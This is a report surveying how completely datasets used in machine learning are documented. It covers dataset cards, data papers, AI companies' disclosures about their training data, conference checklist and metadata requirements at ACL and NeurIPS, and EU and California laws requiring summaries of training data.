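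Yang and colleagues tried to estimate how a card's section on using the dataset affects downloads. They trained a language model to predict downloads from a card's text, then deleted that section from cards that had one. Predicted downloads fell by 1.85%, but no users saw the shortened cards. If experienced creators tend to write usage sections and also make popular datasets, the model would predict more downloads for cards with those sections even if the sections had no effect.

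A better test would be to ask a random half of the creators whose datasets lack cards to write one, then compare downloads between the two halves. Even comparing each dataset's downloads before and after it got a card would be more informative than a single snapshot.

The link with downloads shows that people usually download datasets with at least some documentation, so users are better off than the 30.9% figure suggests. But cards may be more useful for the undocumented datasets. Users of a famous dataset can often find papers and forum posts about it, while a card may be the only source of information about an obscure one.

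### A yes/no test for 100 popular datasets

*Completeness of Datasets Documentation on ML/AI repositories* covers the 25 most popular datasets, judged mainly by downloads or views, from each of Hugging Face, Kaggle, OpenML and the UC Irvine Machine Learning Repository (UCI). Although the text went online in 2025, Rondina, Vetrò and De Martin first published the study in 2023, so it doesn't describe recent practice.

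They based their test sheet largely on the datasheet, but reduced its questions to short items that a reader could mark as present or absent. They scored an item 1 if they could find the information and 0 if they couldn't, and left out items that didn't apply. For example, they scored consent only for datasets about people. A dataset's completeness was the average of its item scores.

Very few datasets scored above 50%. Hugging Face had the highest average and UCI the lowest, but the differences between sites were small. Documentation was most complete for uses, followed by the reasons for creating the dataset, and least complete for collection and processing. The table shows how many of the datasets documented some of the items.

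| Item | All sites | Hugging Face | Kaggle | OpenML | UCI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks people have used it for | 95% | 92% | 100% | 100% | 88% |
| Licence and terms of use | 79% | 48% | 68% | 100% | 100% |
| How the creators collected the data | 53% | 52% | 60% | 64% | 36% |
| Missing values | 50% | 0% | 12% | 100% | 88% |
| How they processed or labelled it | 39% | 32% | 24% | 56% | 44% |
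| Updates | 38% | 100% | 52% | 0% | 0% |
| Owner's contact details | 30% | 20% | 80% | 16% | 4% |
| Uses to avoid | 2% | 8% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Uses scored high mostly because the documentation described how people had already used the data. Only two datasets, both on Hugging Face, had any information about uses to avoid. Only two of the 38 datasets about people had information about consent.

Maintenance varied greatly between sites. Most pages named whoever hosted or supported the dataset, but none of the 100 listed errors or explained what would happen to old versions.

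Several of the largest differences probably come from the design of the sites rather than from how careful the dataset creators were. All 25 datasets on OpenML had information about missing values, and none on Hugging Face did. Rondina and colleagues found that items tended to be common where a site's own metadata included them and almost absent elsewhere. A site can improve its completeness scores by adding a field or by computing the answer itself, although computing works better for missing values than for consent.

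The researchers read only the page where users download the data. This reasonably tests what a user sees, but it gives a low score to a dataset whose creators explained everything in an article. It also gives no credit for honestly answering "unknown", as Bender and Friedman asked, because the information is still missing.

### Recordings of people's voices

Hutiri, Cimpoi and colleagues (2025), in *TEDI*, avoided the first of these problems by also reading papers, datasheets and project websites. TEDI, short for Trustworthy and Ethical Dataset Indicators, is a list of 143 things that documentation might mention. The team selected 114 datasets containing human voices, mostly ones cited often by August 2024, and compared them by how their creators had obtained the data.

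Creators who recorded people themselves or recruited them online were more likely to write about ethics than those who scraped recordings from the web. Just over half of the creators who used crowdsourcing mentioned whether they had paid people. Those who scraped recordings wrote almost nothing about ethics beyond ownership and licensing, and largely omitted consent and privacy.

Some of those blanks probably mean "no", since people who scrape videos rarely ask everyone in them for permission. Most collections of more than 1,000 hours were scraped, so the largest datasets often had the poorest documentation.

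These results are based on lenient scoring. Hutiri and colleagues grouped the indicators into categories and counted a category as covered if the documentation mentioned any one of its indicators. A passing reference to consent was enough to cover the consent category, which has nine indicators.

For *Right the Docs*, Reid and Williams (2023) interviewed 13 practitioners and examined the documentation of nine voice datasets. They called the documentation "inchoate, inadequate and incommensurate"; the last word means that readers couldn't easily compare one dataset with another. One interviewee needed a balance of men's and women's voices to train and test a system, but sometimes had to search the recordings to find out what they contained, and sometimes never found out. Even two fairly well documented datasets can be hard to compare if their creators report different things.

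### Data papers in scientific journals

Scientists often describe a dataset in a data paper, a journal article written mainly for that purpose. For *On the Readiness of Scientific Data Papers* (2024), Giner-Miguelez, Gómez and Cabot used software built around a language model to analyse 4,041 data papers published in the journals *Scientific Data* and *Data in Brief* from 2015 to June 2023. Most of the datasets weren't made for machine learning, but developers may still train systems on them.

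Nearly all the papers recommended uses (97.2%) and described how the scientists collected the data (97.4%). Only 8.14% explained the limits on generalising from the data, and 0.42%, or 17 papers, included a maintenance policy. Of the papers about people, 12.35% discussed social concerns such as bias or privacy. Of the papers whose data was labelled by people, 3.56% described the labellers.

The missing limits can be important. One of the few papers that included them, on a climate dataset, warned against using the data to study trends near the US borders with Mexico and Canada. Many of the weather stations there hadn't operated throughout the period from 1950 to 2013, so an apparent change in the climate might be a change in the stations. Users would have trouble guessing this from the data alone.

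Both journals ask authors in their instructions about the data's uses and origins, which probably explains why so many papers covered them. In *Scientific Data*, 12.37% of papers explained the data's limits, compared with only 0.68% in *Data in Brief*. Across both journals, that share rose from 3.3% in 2016 to 12.35% in 2022.

The percentages are approximate because the software made mistakes. For example, it identified descriptions of the people who collected the data in 3.91% of papers, but some of these described the people being studied instead. Giner-Miguelez and colleagues also counted an item as present no matter how little detail the paper gave.

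These counts cover the information in papers, whatever form it takes, so they don't show how many researchers use a datasheet or data statement. The same team came closer to measuring that when it examined 232 dataset papers from NeurIPS between 2021 and 2023 and found that 90.95% had dataset documentation attached. But that figure combines different forms of documentation, and NeurIPS encouraged authors to use them, so it is weak evidence of what researchers in general do.

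### What AI companies disclose about training data

Companies that sell access to AI models usually keep their training data private, so outsiders have no dataset card to read. Outsiders can best compare these companies by what they choose to reveal. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 companies on 100 yes/no items about their main foundation model, a large model that people can use or adapt for many purposes.

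Twelve of the items cover how the company acquired its data, including web crawling, licensed material and the treatment of data workers. Five cover the data's size, languages and subject matter, whether any outsider has access to it, and whether someone else could recreate it from the description. The table shows the share of these items each company disclosed.

| Company | Model | How it acquired the data | What the data is like |
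|---|---|---|---|
| IBM | Granite 3.3 | 100% | 100% |
| AI21 Labs | Jamba 1.6 | 92% | 0% |
| Writer | Palmyra X5 | 58% | 40% |
| Google | Gemini 2.5 | 33% | 0% |
| Meta | Llama 4 | 33% | 20% |
| Anthropic | Claude 4 | 25% | 0% |
| Alibaba | Qwen 3 | 17% | 20% |
| DeepSeek | DeepSeek-R1 | 17% | 20% |
| Amazon | Nova Premier | 17% | 0% |
| OpenAI | o3 | 8% | 0% |
| Midjourney | Midjourney V7 | 0% | 0% |
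| Mistral | Mistral Medium 3 | 0% | 0% |
| xAI | Grok 3 | 0% | 0% |
| Average | | 31% | 15% |

Eight of the 13 companies revealed none of the five facts about the data itself. Meta, Alibaba and DeepSeek each revealed one of them, the size. OpenAI's 8% is one item out of 12.

A company can score highly without fully describing its data. For most kinds of data, Wan and colleagues asked only for the five largest sources, because they had learned from earlier editions that companies wouldn't list everything.

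Wan and colleagues suggested that copyright lawsuits discourage companies from describing their data, but they also pointed to the wide range of scores as evidence that companies have a choice. IBM's result supports this, although IBM sells mainly to businesses, and such companies were generally more open than those with products for the public.

The summary page for Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) reports that the average score across all 100 items fell by 17 points from 2024, to 41. The researchers had replaced more than half of the items and made others stricter, so the drop doesn't necessarily mean that companies became that much more secretive. A clearer sign of secrecy is that only 30% of the companies they approached agreed to submit a report, down from 74% the year before. For six of the 13 companies scored, including Anthropic and xAI, the researchers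 had to gather public information themselves.

The 2025 edition is the latest, and the companies have since released newer models. More recent evidence covers only open-weight models, which anyone can download. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) examined 16 notable open releases and found that none provided the training-data information that the Open Source Initiative's definition requires. Mozilla also described a Swiss public consortium that released its data along with its model, so at least some developers can disclose their data fully. California and the European Union now require companies to publish summaries of their training data, as Orr (2026) noted in *What Training Dataset Transparency Mandates Hide*.

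### Is the documentation accurate?

A dataset card or datasheet can be complete and still wrong. A creator who falsely wrote "all participants consented" would score higher for completeness than one who left the item blank, although the false answer is more likely to mislead readers.

None of the large counts of cards, repository pages and data papers measured whether the documentation was accurate. Yang and colleagues checked whether there was text under a heading. Lang Oreamuno and colleagues also checked whether the text was about the subject of the heading, but they didn't open the datasets to see whether it was true. Rondina and colleagues described completeness as the first thing to measure, before correctness. Hutiri and colleagues gave extra credit for evidence, such as a copy of the message that participants received, but they warned that a "yes" didn't confirm anything about the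 dataset itself.

Hutiri and colleagues cited audits by Shayne Longpre and others, who found that a dataset's licence often conflicted with the licences of its source material. A company could therefore follow the stated licence and still break someone else's terms. Licences are among the most commonly documented items on some repositories, but their presence is weak evidence that the data is safe to use.

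Examining an individual dataset can reveal problems that its documentation omits. In 2021 Jack Bandy and Nicholas Vincent wrote a datasheet for BookCorpus, a collection of books that others had assembled to train language models. According to Lang Oreamuno and colleagues, Bandy and Vincent found copyright problems, duplicates and biases that the existing documentation hadn't mentioned. Finding duplicates requires examining the books themselves, which takes far longer than marking whether an item is present in the documentation.

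Researchers could run a similar check on a random sample of cards, comparing the stated size, languages and labels with the files and asking the creators for evidence of consent and payment. However, the creators who agreed to help might well be the ones with the best records.

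## Do conferences and journals require documentation, and does requiring it work?

Most dataset creators write little documentation when it is voluntary. Some conferences now require checklist answers or machine-readable metadata, but they leave full data statements and datasheets optional. When a conference requires a file that software can check for, authors nearly always supply it. The evidence that requirements lead authors to describe their data better is much weaker.

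### A mandate imagined for 2028

Bender and Friedman wanted every paper that presented a language dataset, or reported experiments on one, to include a long or short data statement. But they worried about making statements compulsory too soon, and wrote a scenario to show what could go wrong.

In the scenario, researchers already use data statements widely when the ACL proposes, in 2026, to standardise and require them. After a public discussion, it adopts a standard in 2028. Every paper must then include a data statement with fixed fields, completed to strict specifications so that software can compare datasets across the field. Many of the expected benefits follow, but the number of papers from under-represented regions soon falls sharply, and researchers everywhere publish fewer new datasets.

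In a hypothetical scenario by Bender and Friedman, the ACL surveys researchers and finds two problems with requiring data statements. Its conferences are rejecting papers from institutions new to the ACL because the statements are missing or inadequate, and some researchers are reusing old datasets instead of making new ones because they can copy the existing statements. The ACL sets up a mentoring service and considers relaxing the standard. Bender and Friedman conclude that data statements should be in wide use before anyone standardises them, and that mentoring should start before such problems appear.

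ACL's actual rule is milder. Authors must complete a checklist, and the accompanying guidance lists data statements among several useful tools.

### The ACL's checklist

ACL Rolling Review (ARR) organises peer review for the ACL's main conferences. Since 2022, authors have had to complete its Responsible NLP Research checklist when they submit a paper. Of the checklist's 18 detailed questions, 11 are about data and annotators, though the questions on data also cover code and models.

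| Question | Authors say whether they... |
|---|---|
| B1 | cited the creators of the data, code and models they used |
| B2 | discussed licences or terms of use |
| B3 | used existing material as its creators intended, and stated the intended use of anything new |
| B4 | looked for offensive content and for information that identifies people, and protected those people |
| B5 | documented what the material covers, such as subject areas, languages and demographic groups |
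| B6 | gave statistics, such as the number of examples |
| D1 | included the full instructions to annotators, with any warnings about risks |
| D2 | explained how they recruited and paid people, and whether the pay was adequate |
| D3 | discussed consent |
| D4 | had approval or an exemption from an ethics board |
| D5 | described annotators' basic demographics and location |

Authors answer each question "yes", "no" or "N/A". After a "yes", they give the number of the section that contains the information. After a "no", they explain why the information is missing or supply it. A "no" is not a reason for rejection. ARR's example of a good reason for missing information is that the authors couldn't find a dataset's licence. But ARR will reject a paper without review (desk rejection) if its authors systematically leave out section numbers and explanations.

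The checklist therefore requires authors to explain why information is missing, but not to supply it. A team that had three students label abusive posts could answer "no" to D5 and explain that describing the students might identify them. This would satisfy the rule and protect the students, but readers would know no more about who had labelled the data.

The guidance for B5 links to data statements, datasheets and Hugging Face's dataset cards. The guidance for D5 also mentions a data statement, but confusingly, that part is about the people who wrote the texts, while the question is about annotators. Authors who described only one group could reasonably answer "yes".

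NLP conferences encourage datasheets but don't require them. They do require the checklist, which ARR has built into its submission form, although Winata and colleagues wrote that both were only encouraged.

Until recently, usually only reviewers and editors saw the checklist answers. In *EMNLP 2025 to include Responsible NLP Checklists as Paper Appendices* (2025), ARR announced that it would publish the completed checklists of accepted papers, starting with EMNLP, one of the ACL's largest conferences. ARR hoped that authors would think more carefully about answers that everyone could read, and warned that misleading answers could lead to desk rejection.

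### From free text to metadata at NeurIPS

NeurIPS opened a separate track for papers on datasets and benchmarks in 2021. The track's rules required authors to document any new dataset in a supplement, provide a plan for hosting and maintaining the data, and accept responsibility for any violation of other people's rights (NeurIPS, 2021). The rules recommended datasheets, data statements and nutrition labels but let authors choose the form. Reviewers considered the completeness of the documentation when they judged a paper.

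NeurIPS made its rules stricter in 2025. Authors had to submit a Croissant file with their paper and give reviewers access to the data without a request, and NeurIPS could desk-reject papers whose data was inaccessible (NeurIPS, 2025). Winata and colleagues also list a formal checklist among that year's requirements.

In 2026 the track became "Evaluations and Datasets", and its chairs extended the metadata requirement. Vanschoren, Palla and colleagues (2026), in *Responsible AI metadata requirements for the Evaluations and Datasets Track NeurIPS 2026*, announced that each Croissant file must now include responsible-AI fields as well as the core ones. The NeurIPS guidelines require authors to cover:

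- the dataset's limitations, and any uses they advise against
- known or suspected biases
- personal or sensitive information
- suitable uses, with evidence that the data measures what it is supposed to measure
- possible social effects, good and bad
- whether any of the data is synthetic
- the datasets it came from
- how people or software collected, processed and labelled it

If an answer won't fit in the file, authors can point to a section of the paper. Reviewers check that the information is there, and a paper can be rejected if it is missing. NeurIPS can also desk-reject a paper if the Croissant file is invalid, and can remove an accepted paper if the authors don't release the data by the final deadline. Authors can restrict access to sensitive material, such as medical records, if there is an established and reasonably quick way for people to apply.

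These rules resemble the mandate in Bender and Friedman's scenario more closely than the ACL's checklist does, because they combine fixed fields, software checks and the threat of rejection. However, they apply to fewer papers, since only authors who introduce new data have to follow them (NeurIPS, 2026). Bender and Friedman wanted a short statement even from researchers who reused a well-known dataset.

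The fields also emphasize people less than a data statement does. Authors have to describe the teams that collected and labelled the data, but the speakers don't have a separate field. Authors can describe them under biases or sensitive information. The guidelines' summary of the fields doesn't mention consent or pay.

### Other conferences and journals

Winata and colleagues surveyed other conferences in 2025. Interspeech, a conference on speech technology, had introduced a checklist in 2024. Authors had to say whether their data was public and report the languages, the hours of audio and the number of examples, in total and for each label. These details wouldn't tell a developer whether the recordings included older speakers. LREC required information about datasets at submission but didn't require a structured form. ICML and ICLR, two of the largest machine-learning conferences, didn't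 require a checklist or datasheet for dataset papers.

Winata and colleagues knew of no major computer vision conference that enforced or promoted either kind of document. This may be slightly too harsh, since *Reproducibility in NLP* (Magnusson, Smith and Dodge, 2023) reports that three of these conferences gave authors a checklist but didn't collect the answers.

In data journals such as *Scientific Data* and *Data in Brief*, the article itself documents the dataset. *Nature* requires a reporting checklist for life sciences papers, and that checklist partly inspired the one NeurIPS adopted in 2019.

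| Venue | What authors must supply | Datasheet or data statement | Enforcement |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACL Rolling Review (2026) | Checklist answers | Suggested | Desk rejection for systematic gaps; possible for misleading answers |
| NeurIPS dataset track (2021) | Documentation in any form | Recommended | Reviewers considered completeness |
| NeurIPS dataset track (2026) | Croissant file with core and responsible-AI fields | Not required | Software checks; possible rejection for an invalid file or missing fields |
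| Interspeech (2025) | Checklist answers | Not required | No penalty reported |
| *Scientific Data*, *Data in Brief* | An article describing the data | Not required | Editors and reviewers |

### Do authors comply?

Authors do provide documentation when the requirement is a file. Al Attrach and colleagues tried to retrieve Croissant files for all 497 papers that the NeurIPS track accepted in 2025, and succeeded for 426 (85.7%). Compliance was probably higher than this suggests. Of the 425 papers with a public link to a dataset, 423 had a Croissant file. Only three of the other 72 had one, but some of those 72 may not have introduced a dataset, since the track also accepts papers on tools and methods.

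By comparison, fewer than a third of the datasets on Hugging Face had a card in 2023, when writing one was voluntary. But producing a Croissant file takes much less effort than writing a card. In 2025 most authors only had to upload their data to a platform such as Hugging Face and download the file it generated. The responsible-AI fields added in 2026 are a harder test of whether requiring documentation works, because people have to write the answers.

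The 2025 figure also covers only accepted papers. The track chairs' account of that year's reviewing, *Reflecting on the 2025 Review Process from the Datasets and Benchmarks Chairs* (2025), doesn't report how many papers they rejected for missing metadata or inaccessible data.

### Do they write more about their data?

Giner-Miguelez and colleagues compared 232 dataset papers from the NeurIPS track with papers from the two data journals. At NeurIPS, 65.08% of papers explained the limits on generalising from the data, compared with 8.14% in the journals. For social concerns, such as bias and privacy, the figures were 58.36% and 12.35%. Among papers on language data, 72.22% at NeurIPS described the circumstances in which people produced the language, compared with 17.21% in the journals.

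These differences are large, and NeurIPS required documentation throughout the period they cover, 2021 to 2023. But NeurIPS authors write for people who train models and need to know how far the data generalises. A soil scientist publishing measurements in a journal may never have considered that question. The gap for language data is harder to explain this way because the subject is the same, though the authors still came from different fields and expected different readers. Nobody can compare the track's papers before and after the rule, because NeurIPS has required documentation since the track's first year.

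Magnusson and colleagues compared papers from before and after an older checklist, which was mostly about experiments. The ACL's conferences introduced this NLP Reproducibility Checklist in 2020 to remind authors of details that other researchers would need to repeat their work. Authors had to fill it in but didn't have to include the details in the paper. Magnusson and colleagues obtained the answers for 10,405 submissions to four conferences in 2020 and 2021, and compared the accepted papers with 50 papers from 2018 that an earlier team, including Smith and Dodge, had read and coded. Eight of the ten details they could compare, which included settings and summary statistics, were more common after the checklist was introduced.

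The weakness of this comparison is that the earlier figures come from people who read the papers, while the later ones come from authors' own answers, which can overstate what they did. At NeurIPS in 2019, 38.8% of authors said they had provided their code, but the figure fell to 27.7% when at least one reviewer checked. If NLP authors overstated by the same 11 points, a detail would look 11 points more common after the checklist even if nothing had changed. Magnusson and colleagues acknowledged this and described their result only as potential evidence of improvement. They also found that the answers hardly changed from one conference to the next once the checklist was in place.

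Their figures on data are less encouraging. About 44.5% of submissions had new data, and for 14.1% of these, some 650 papers, the authors said they hadn't described how they collected it. Nearly one in 11 neither described the collection nor shared the data, which left reviewers little to assess. The conferences still accepted 28.9% of these papers, compared with 39.4% of all submissions. Reviewers may have valued other parts of the papers, but they didn't treat documentation as essential.

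The checklist had only one question on how authors collected new data, covering everything from annotators' instructions to quality control. Magnusson and colleagues recommended separate questions, so that organisers could see which details were missing. ARR's current checklist has separate questions about instructions, recruitment and pay, consent, ethics approval and demographics.

### Eight years of papers on annotation

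*Who Annotates in NLP?* (Kunilovskaya, Bhatia and colleagues, 2026) tests the current checklist more directly. The study used a language model to read 1,603 papers from ACL conferences and an ACL journal, published between 2018 and 2025, and to record how they described each of 2,667 annotation tasks. Each task's score was the share of relevant details that the paper reported, so a task with nine of 15 relevant details reported scored 0.6.

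In a check on 72 tasks that people had coded by hand, the model matched the final human answers 79.9% of the time, about as often as two people agreed with each other (79.2%). Individual scores may therefore be wrong, but the averages are reasonable for following trends.

The researchers used interrupted time-series analysis, fitting a trend line to scores from before the checklist arrived in 2022 and comparing later scores with the line's continuation. Scores had been rising steadily since 2018, rose modestly in 2022, and then improved more slowly than before. The researchers found no evidence that the checklist had produced a substantial immediate improvement.

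This comparison is fairer than the one for the older checklist, because the same model read the papers from every year. But the analysis has only eight yearly averages, four before the change and four from 2022 onwards. The early rise could not have continued indefinitely, since no score can exceed 1, and the easiest improvements may have come first. Conferences also adopted the checklist at different times, and NeurIPS had introduced a similar one in 2021, so some authors may have changed their habits early. A comparison with NLP conferences that had no such checklist would help separate the checklist's effect from a general change in the field.

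The researchers found that a change in the mix of papers can't fully explain why average scores levelled off. After 2022, many more papers used people to judge the output of models, and authors describe that work less fully than the creation of datasets. The growing share of such papers could have held back the average, but scores levelled off at about the same time for both kinds of work.

The overall score is also an imperfect measure of this checklist. It includes matters that the checklist has no specific question about, such as annotators' training and how often they agreed, and leaves out consent and ethics approval, which the checklist does cover. Across all eight years, authors reported how they recruited annotators in 90.4% of tasks, but whether they trained them in only 18.7% and how well the annotators knew the language in 24.0%. The high figure for recruitment is not clear evidence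 that the checklist's question on recruitment works, because it includes papers written before the checklist existed.

One result suggests that the checklist may have helped weaker venues. The main ACL conference and its North American counterpart, NAACL, started with much lower scores than EMNLP, but the three had similar scores by the later years. However, ACL and NAACL were already catching up before 2022.

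### A longer record in medicine

Medicine has had reporting rules for much longer. CONSORT is a list of what researchers should include when they report a randomised clinical trial, and Bender and Friedman cited it as one of the models for data statements. Systematic reviews have generally found that trial reports were more complete in journals that endorse CONSORT than in other journals, although many reports in the endorsing journals still lacked important details.

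These comparisons have the same weakness as those in computing. Journals chose whether to endorse CONSORT, and those that did may already have had more careful editors or attracted better researchers. Endorsement can also range from a sentence in the instructions to a compulsory checklist. And clinical trials are far more alike than datasets are, so it is easier to write one list that suits them all.

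Randomly assigning the requirement would show more clearly whether it works, and ARR is well placed to try this because its submission system serves many conferences. It could require a data statement from a random half of authors with new datasets, then have people judge the dataset descriptions in all the papers without knowing which authors had to write a statement.

### Are authors just ticking boxes?

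Jinnath and Zhao (2026), in *Is the ACL Responsible NLP Checklist a Box-Ticking Exercise?*, collected the published checklists of 3,214 EMNLP 2025 papers, which contained 73,922 answers. They looked most closely at the 1,809 main conference papers, whose authors had to explain 2,074 "no" answers. About 45% of these explanations were either blank (213) or ten words or fewer (721).

Jinnath and Zhao called these explanations "poor" or made in bad faith, which is too harsh for the brief ones. ARR's example of an acceptable explanation is 12 words long, but "We couldn't find the dataset's licence" gives the same information in six and would fail Jinnath and Zhao's test. The blank answers are better evidence of carelessness than the brief ones.

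Authors also contradicted themselves in 281 of the main-conference papers (15.5%), answering "no" to a general question and "yes" to a more detailed one that depended on it. For example, they might say they had neither used nor created any data, code or models, then say they had documented them. (The paper's abstract gives a lower figure, 6% of all checklists.) The form could prevent such contradictions by hiding the detailed questions after a "no".

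Some of the other findings are weaker evidence of box-ticking than they first appear. Jinnath and Zhao criticised authors for repeatedly citing the same few sections, but a short paper may well describe all its data in one place, and ARR explicitly allows this. They also reported that far fewer authors answered "yes" to questions about annotators than to other questions, but many NLP papers don't involve annotators, so the correct answer is often "N/A". Although 53% of authors didn't say they had discussed the risks of their work, ARR expects many papers to be basic research with no particular application.

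More seriously, the cited section sometimes didn't contain the answer. Some authors pointed to their "Limitations" section for a discussion of risks when it covered only technical details. Jinnath and Zhao didn't report how often this happened overall, which would be the best evidence of whether a "yes" can be trusted.

Reviewers don't seem to take the answers at face value. In the data from 2020 and 2021, papers with more "yes" answers were generally more likely to be accepted, but those with "yes" for every item were accepted less often than this pattern would predict. Magnusson and colleagues suspected that some authors had answered "yes" throughout to get through the form, and that reviewers had judged the papers on their contents.

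Jinnath and Zhao proposed a minimum word count for explanations, but authors could meet it with padding. Conferences would do better to pick a few "yes" answers at random from each paper and check the sections they cite. Authors wouldn't know which answers would be checked, so they would have reason to be careful with all of them, and reviewers would read far less than if they checked all 18.

### Do reviewers have time for this?

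Even small checks add to the workload when reviewers are scarce. NeurIPS reports that the track had 2,680 reviewers for 1,995 submissions in 2025. If each paper needed four reviews, each reviewer would have about three papers, each possibly with a dataset to inspect. ACL Rolling Review has described its own situation as a "reviewing crisis" and announced a new reviewing policy, planned for October 2026, to cope with the growing number of submissions. Winata and colleagues argued that reviewers often lack the time, tools or guidance to use metadata, which can turn the requirement into a formality.

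A checklist can also save reviewers time by showing them where to find information they would otherwise have to search for or request from the authors. In 2021, 17.0% of ACL and NAACL reviewers who gave feedback found the reproducibility checklist very useful, 59.9% somewhat useful and 23.2% not useful. At NeurIPS in 2019, only 34% of reviewers found a similar checklist useful, although they could also answer that they hadn't read it.

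Software can do some of the reviewers' work. NeurIPS gave automatic validation of metadata as one of its reasons for the 2025 hosting rules, and reviewers no longer have to check whether a file loads. They still have to judge whether the stated limitations are honest and whether the description of the annotators is adequate. Reviewers' workload is therefore a good reason not to expect them to verify everything, but a weaker reason not to require documentation from authors.

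### Do requirements keep people out?

One of two predictions in Bender and Friedman's scenario that conferences could test is that a mandate leads researchers to publish fewer new datasets. Submissions to the NeurIPS track rose from 987 in 2023 to 1,820 in 2024 and 1,995 in 2025, so the stricter rules of 2025 didn't cause a collapse. But growth slowed from 84% to about 10% in the year those rules began. The track's chairs thought it was maturing, which is plausible after several years of rapid growth. The totals also include tools and studies of existing data, so we can't tell from them how the number of new datasets changed.

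Researchers who create data may already be at a disadvantage. Magnusson and colleagues found that submissions with new data had an acceptance rate 5.1 percentage points lower than other submissions, even though most of their authors said they had described how they collected the data. The checklist probably didn't cause this gap, since everyone had to fill it in. But a rule that adds work only for researchers who create datasets gives them another reason to reuse an existing one.

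The other prediction is that fewer papers will come from under-represented regions. Magnusson and colleagues couldn't examine this because their data was anonymous, and the NeurIPS chairs' report has no breakdown by country. The burden is still likely to be uneven. A researcher whose university has no ethics board can't get approval from one, and a first-time author is more likely to misunderstand a form than someone whose colleagues have filled it in many times.

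ARR's rule is easier for such authors to meet because they can answer "no" and explain. NeurIPS is less flexible about the format, but it provides free software for adding the responsible-AI fields and checking the file before submission. It also required authors in the 2026 track to have their data and code ready by the paper deadline, whereas Magnusson and colleagues had suggested letting authors submit checklists, appendices and code a week after the paper.

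Conferences could reduce the risk of exclusion by giving authors a few days to fix missing or invalid documentation before desk-rejecting their papers. They could also publish the number of papers they reject for this reason, broken down by region and by whether any author had published there before. If newcomers made up a much larger share of those rejections than of submissions, organisers would know that the exclusion described in the scenario was happening, and could offer mentoring before those authors gave up.

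## Do laws require dataset documentation?

Laws in the European Union and California require companies to document the data behind some AI products. Neither applies to a dataset merely because someone has released it. A company that trains a public chatbot on a collection of recordings must describe the recordings, but a university that only publishes the collection has no such duty under these laws.

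The EU's AI Act requires companies selling high-risk systems, such as software that ranks job applicants, to prepare a detailed file for regulators. It requires companies offering general-purpose models, such as those behind chatbots, to publish a summary of their training data. A California law, AB 2013, also requires a public summary, but only for generative AI.

### High-risk systems in the EU

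Article 10 of the Act regulates the data itself. The amended text in the European Commission's *Article 10* requires training and test data to be relevant, "sufficiently representative", and as complete and free of errors as possible for the system's purpose. A datasheet sets no such standard, so creators could accurately report that their dataset contains almost no women and still release it. A company selling software to rank female applicants would have to address that gap.

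If the company trained this software on old job applications labelled "hired" or "rejected", it has to account for where the applications came from and, because they are personal data, why employers originally collected them. It also has to cover the labelling and cleaning and state its assumptions, mainly that past hiring decisions show who was good at the job. Then it must examine the data for bias that could lead to illegal discrimination and take steps to reduce any it finds. The data must also suit the place where employers will use the software, which nobody checked in Bender and Friedman's story about the hospital in Abuja. German applications, for example, might not be enough for a product sold in Portugal.

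The file must follow the list in the European Commission's *Annex IV*. Where relevant, the company must describe its training data in "datasheets" that cover provenance, main characteristics, selection, labelling and cleaning. A separate item covers the test data. The Act doesn't define "datasheet", and Annex IV uses the word for descriptions of training methods as well as data, so companies don't have to answer Gebru and colleagues' 50 questions. Annex IV doesn't set a layout either, but *TechOps* (Lucaj, Loosley and colleagues, 2025) offers templates.

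Few people will read these files. Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz (2026), in *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models*, expect companies to meet most of the Act's requirements through internal, confidential documents. An employer who buys the ranking software gets instructions for use but has no right to the file, and so can't compare its datasheets with those of a competing product.

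The high-risk duties don't apply yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026, but the EU postponed them in an amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI. The law came into force on 27 July 2026, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*. The duties now start on 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III of the Act, which include recruitment, according to *Digital Omnibus on Artificial Intelligence* by the Slovenian regulator AKOS. They start on 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already come under EU safety law, such as medical devices.

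The Omnibus also moved the rules on using sensitive data to detect bias from Article 10 to a new Article 4a. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) reports that the change widens the legal basis for using such data. That should ease the conflict between privacy law and bias detection.

### The public summary for general-purpose models

The European Commission's *Article 53* sets out three documentation requirements for general-purpose models under the EU AI Act. Companies must keep a technical file that regulators can request, give information to businesses that build on the model, and publish a "sufficiently detailed summary" of the training content. Free and open-source models are exempt from the first two requirements unless they pose what the Act calls systemic risks, but the summary is required for every general-purpose model.

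Companies must use the European Commission's template, described in its *General FAQ*. The template's first part identifies the company and model, and gives the types of data and their size in broad ranges. The second covers sources, including public datasets, private datasets, websites, users and synthetic data. The third covers copyright opt-outs and the removal of illegal content.

The required detail depends on the source. Companies must name large public datasets. If they used a crawler, a program that downloads web pages automatically, they must give its name, the period of collection, and the top 10% of the domains it scraped. Smaller companies must list only the top 5% or 1,000 domains, whichever is lower. A company that obtained a private dataset from a data broker has to name it only if the dataset's use is already public knowledge, according to the law firm Pinsent Masons.

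The summary is due by the day the model goes on the EU market. If the company later trains the model on more data, it must update the summary every six months, or sooner if the change is significant. These rules have applied to new models since 2 August 2025. Companies have until 2 August 2027 to publish summaries for models already on the market by then, and may leave out information they can't reasonably recover if they say so and explain why. Open Future's *A Step Forward, But Not Far Enough* warned that companies might present new models as updates of old ones to get the later deadline.

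Nobody could enforce the rules for the first year. Since 2 August 2026, the Commission's AI Office has been able to fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. It sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. The questions covered copyright and security, according to Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*.

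The AI Office can check whether a company has filled in the template correctly, but it won't check whether the company used a particular work, according to the Law Society of Ireland's *AI models must now set out training-data provenance*. The office has also opened a whistleblower tool, which could be important because a company's staff are among the few people who would know that a summary was false.

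### California's 12 items

California's AB 2013 became law in September 2024 and took effect on 1 January 2026. It covers generative AI released since 1 January 2022 and available to Californians, whether free or paid (Public.Law, *Civil Code section 3111*). The developer must post training data documentation on its website before each release or substantial modification. The law has no minimum company size and no general exemption for open models (Popular AI, 2026, *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?*). The law exempts systems used solely for security or for operating aircraft, and defence systems available only to federal bodies.

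The documentation must include a high-level summary of the datasets that covers:

- their sources or owners
- how they serve the system's intended purpose
- the number of data points, which can be a range or an estimate
- the types of data points or, for labelled data, the types of labels
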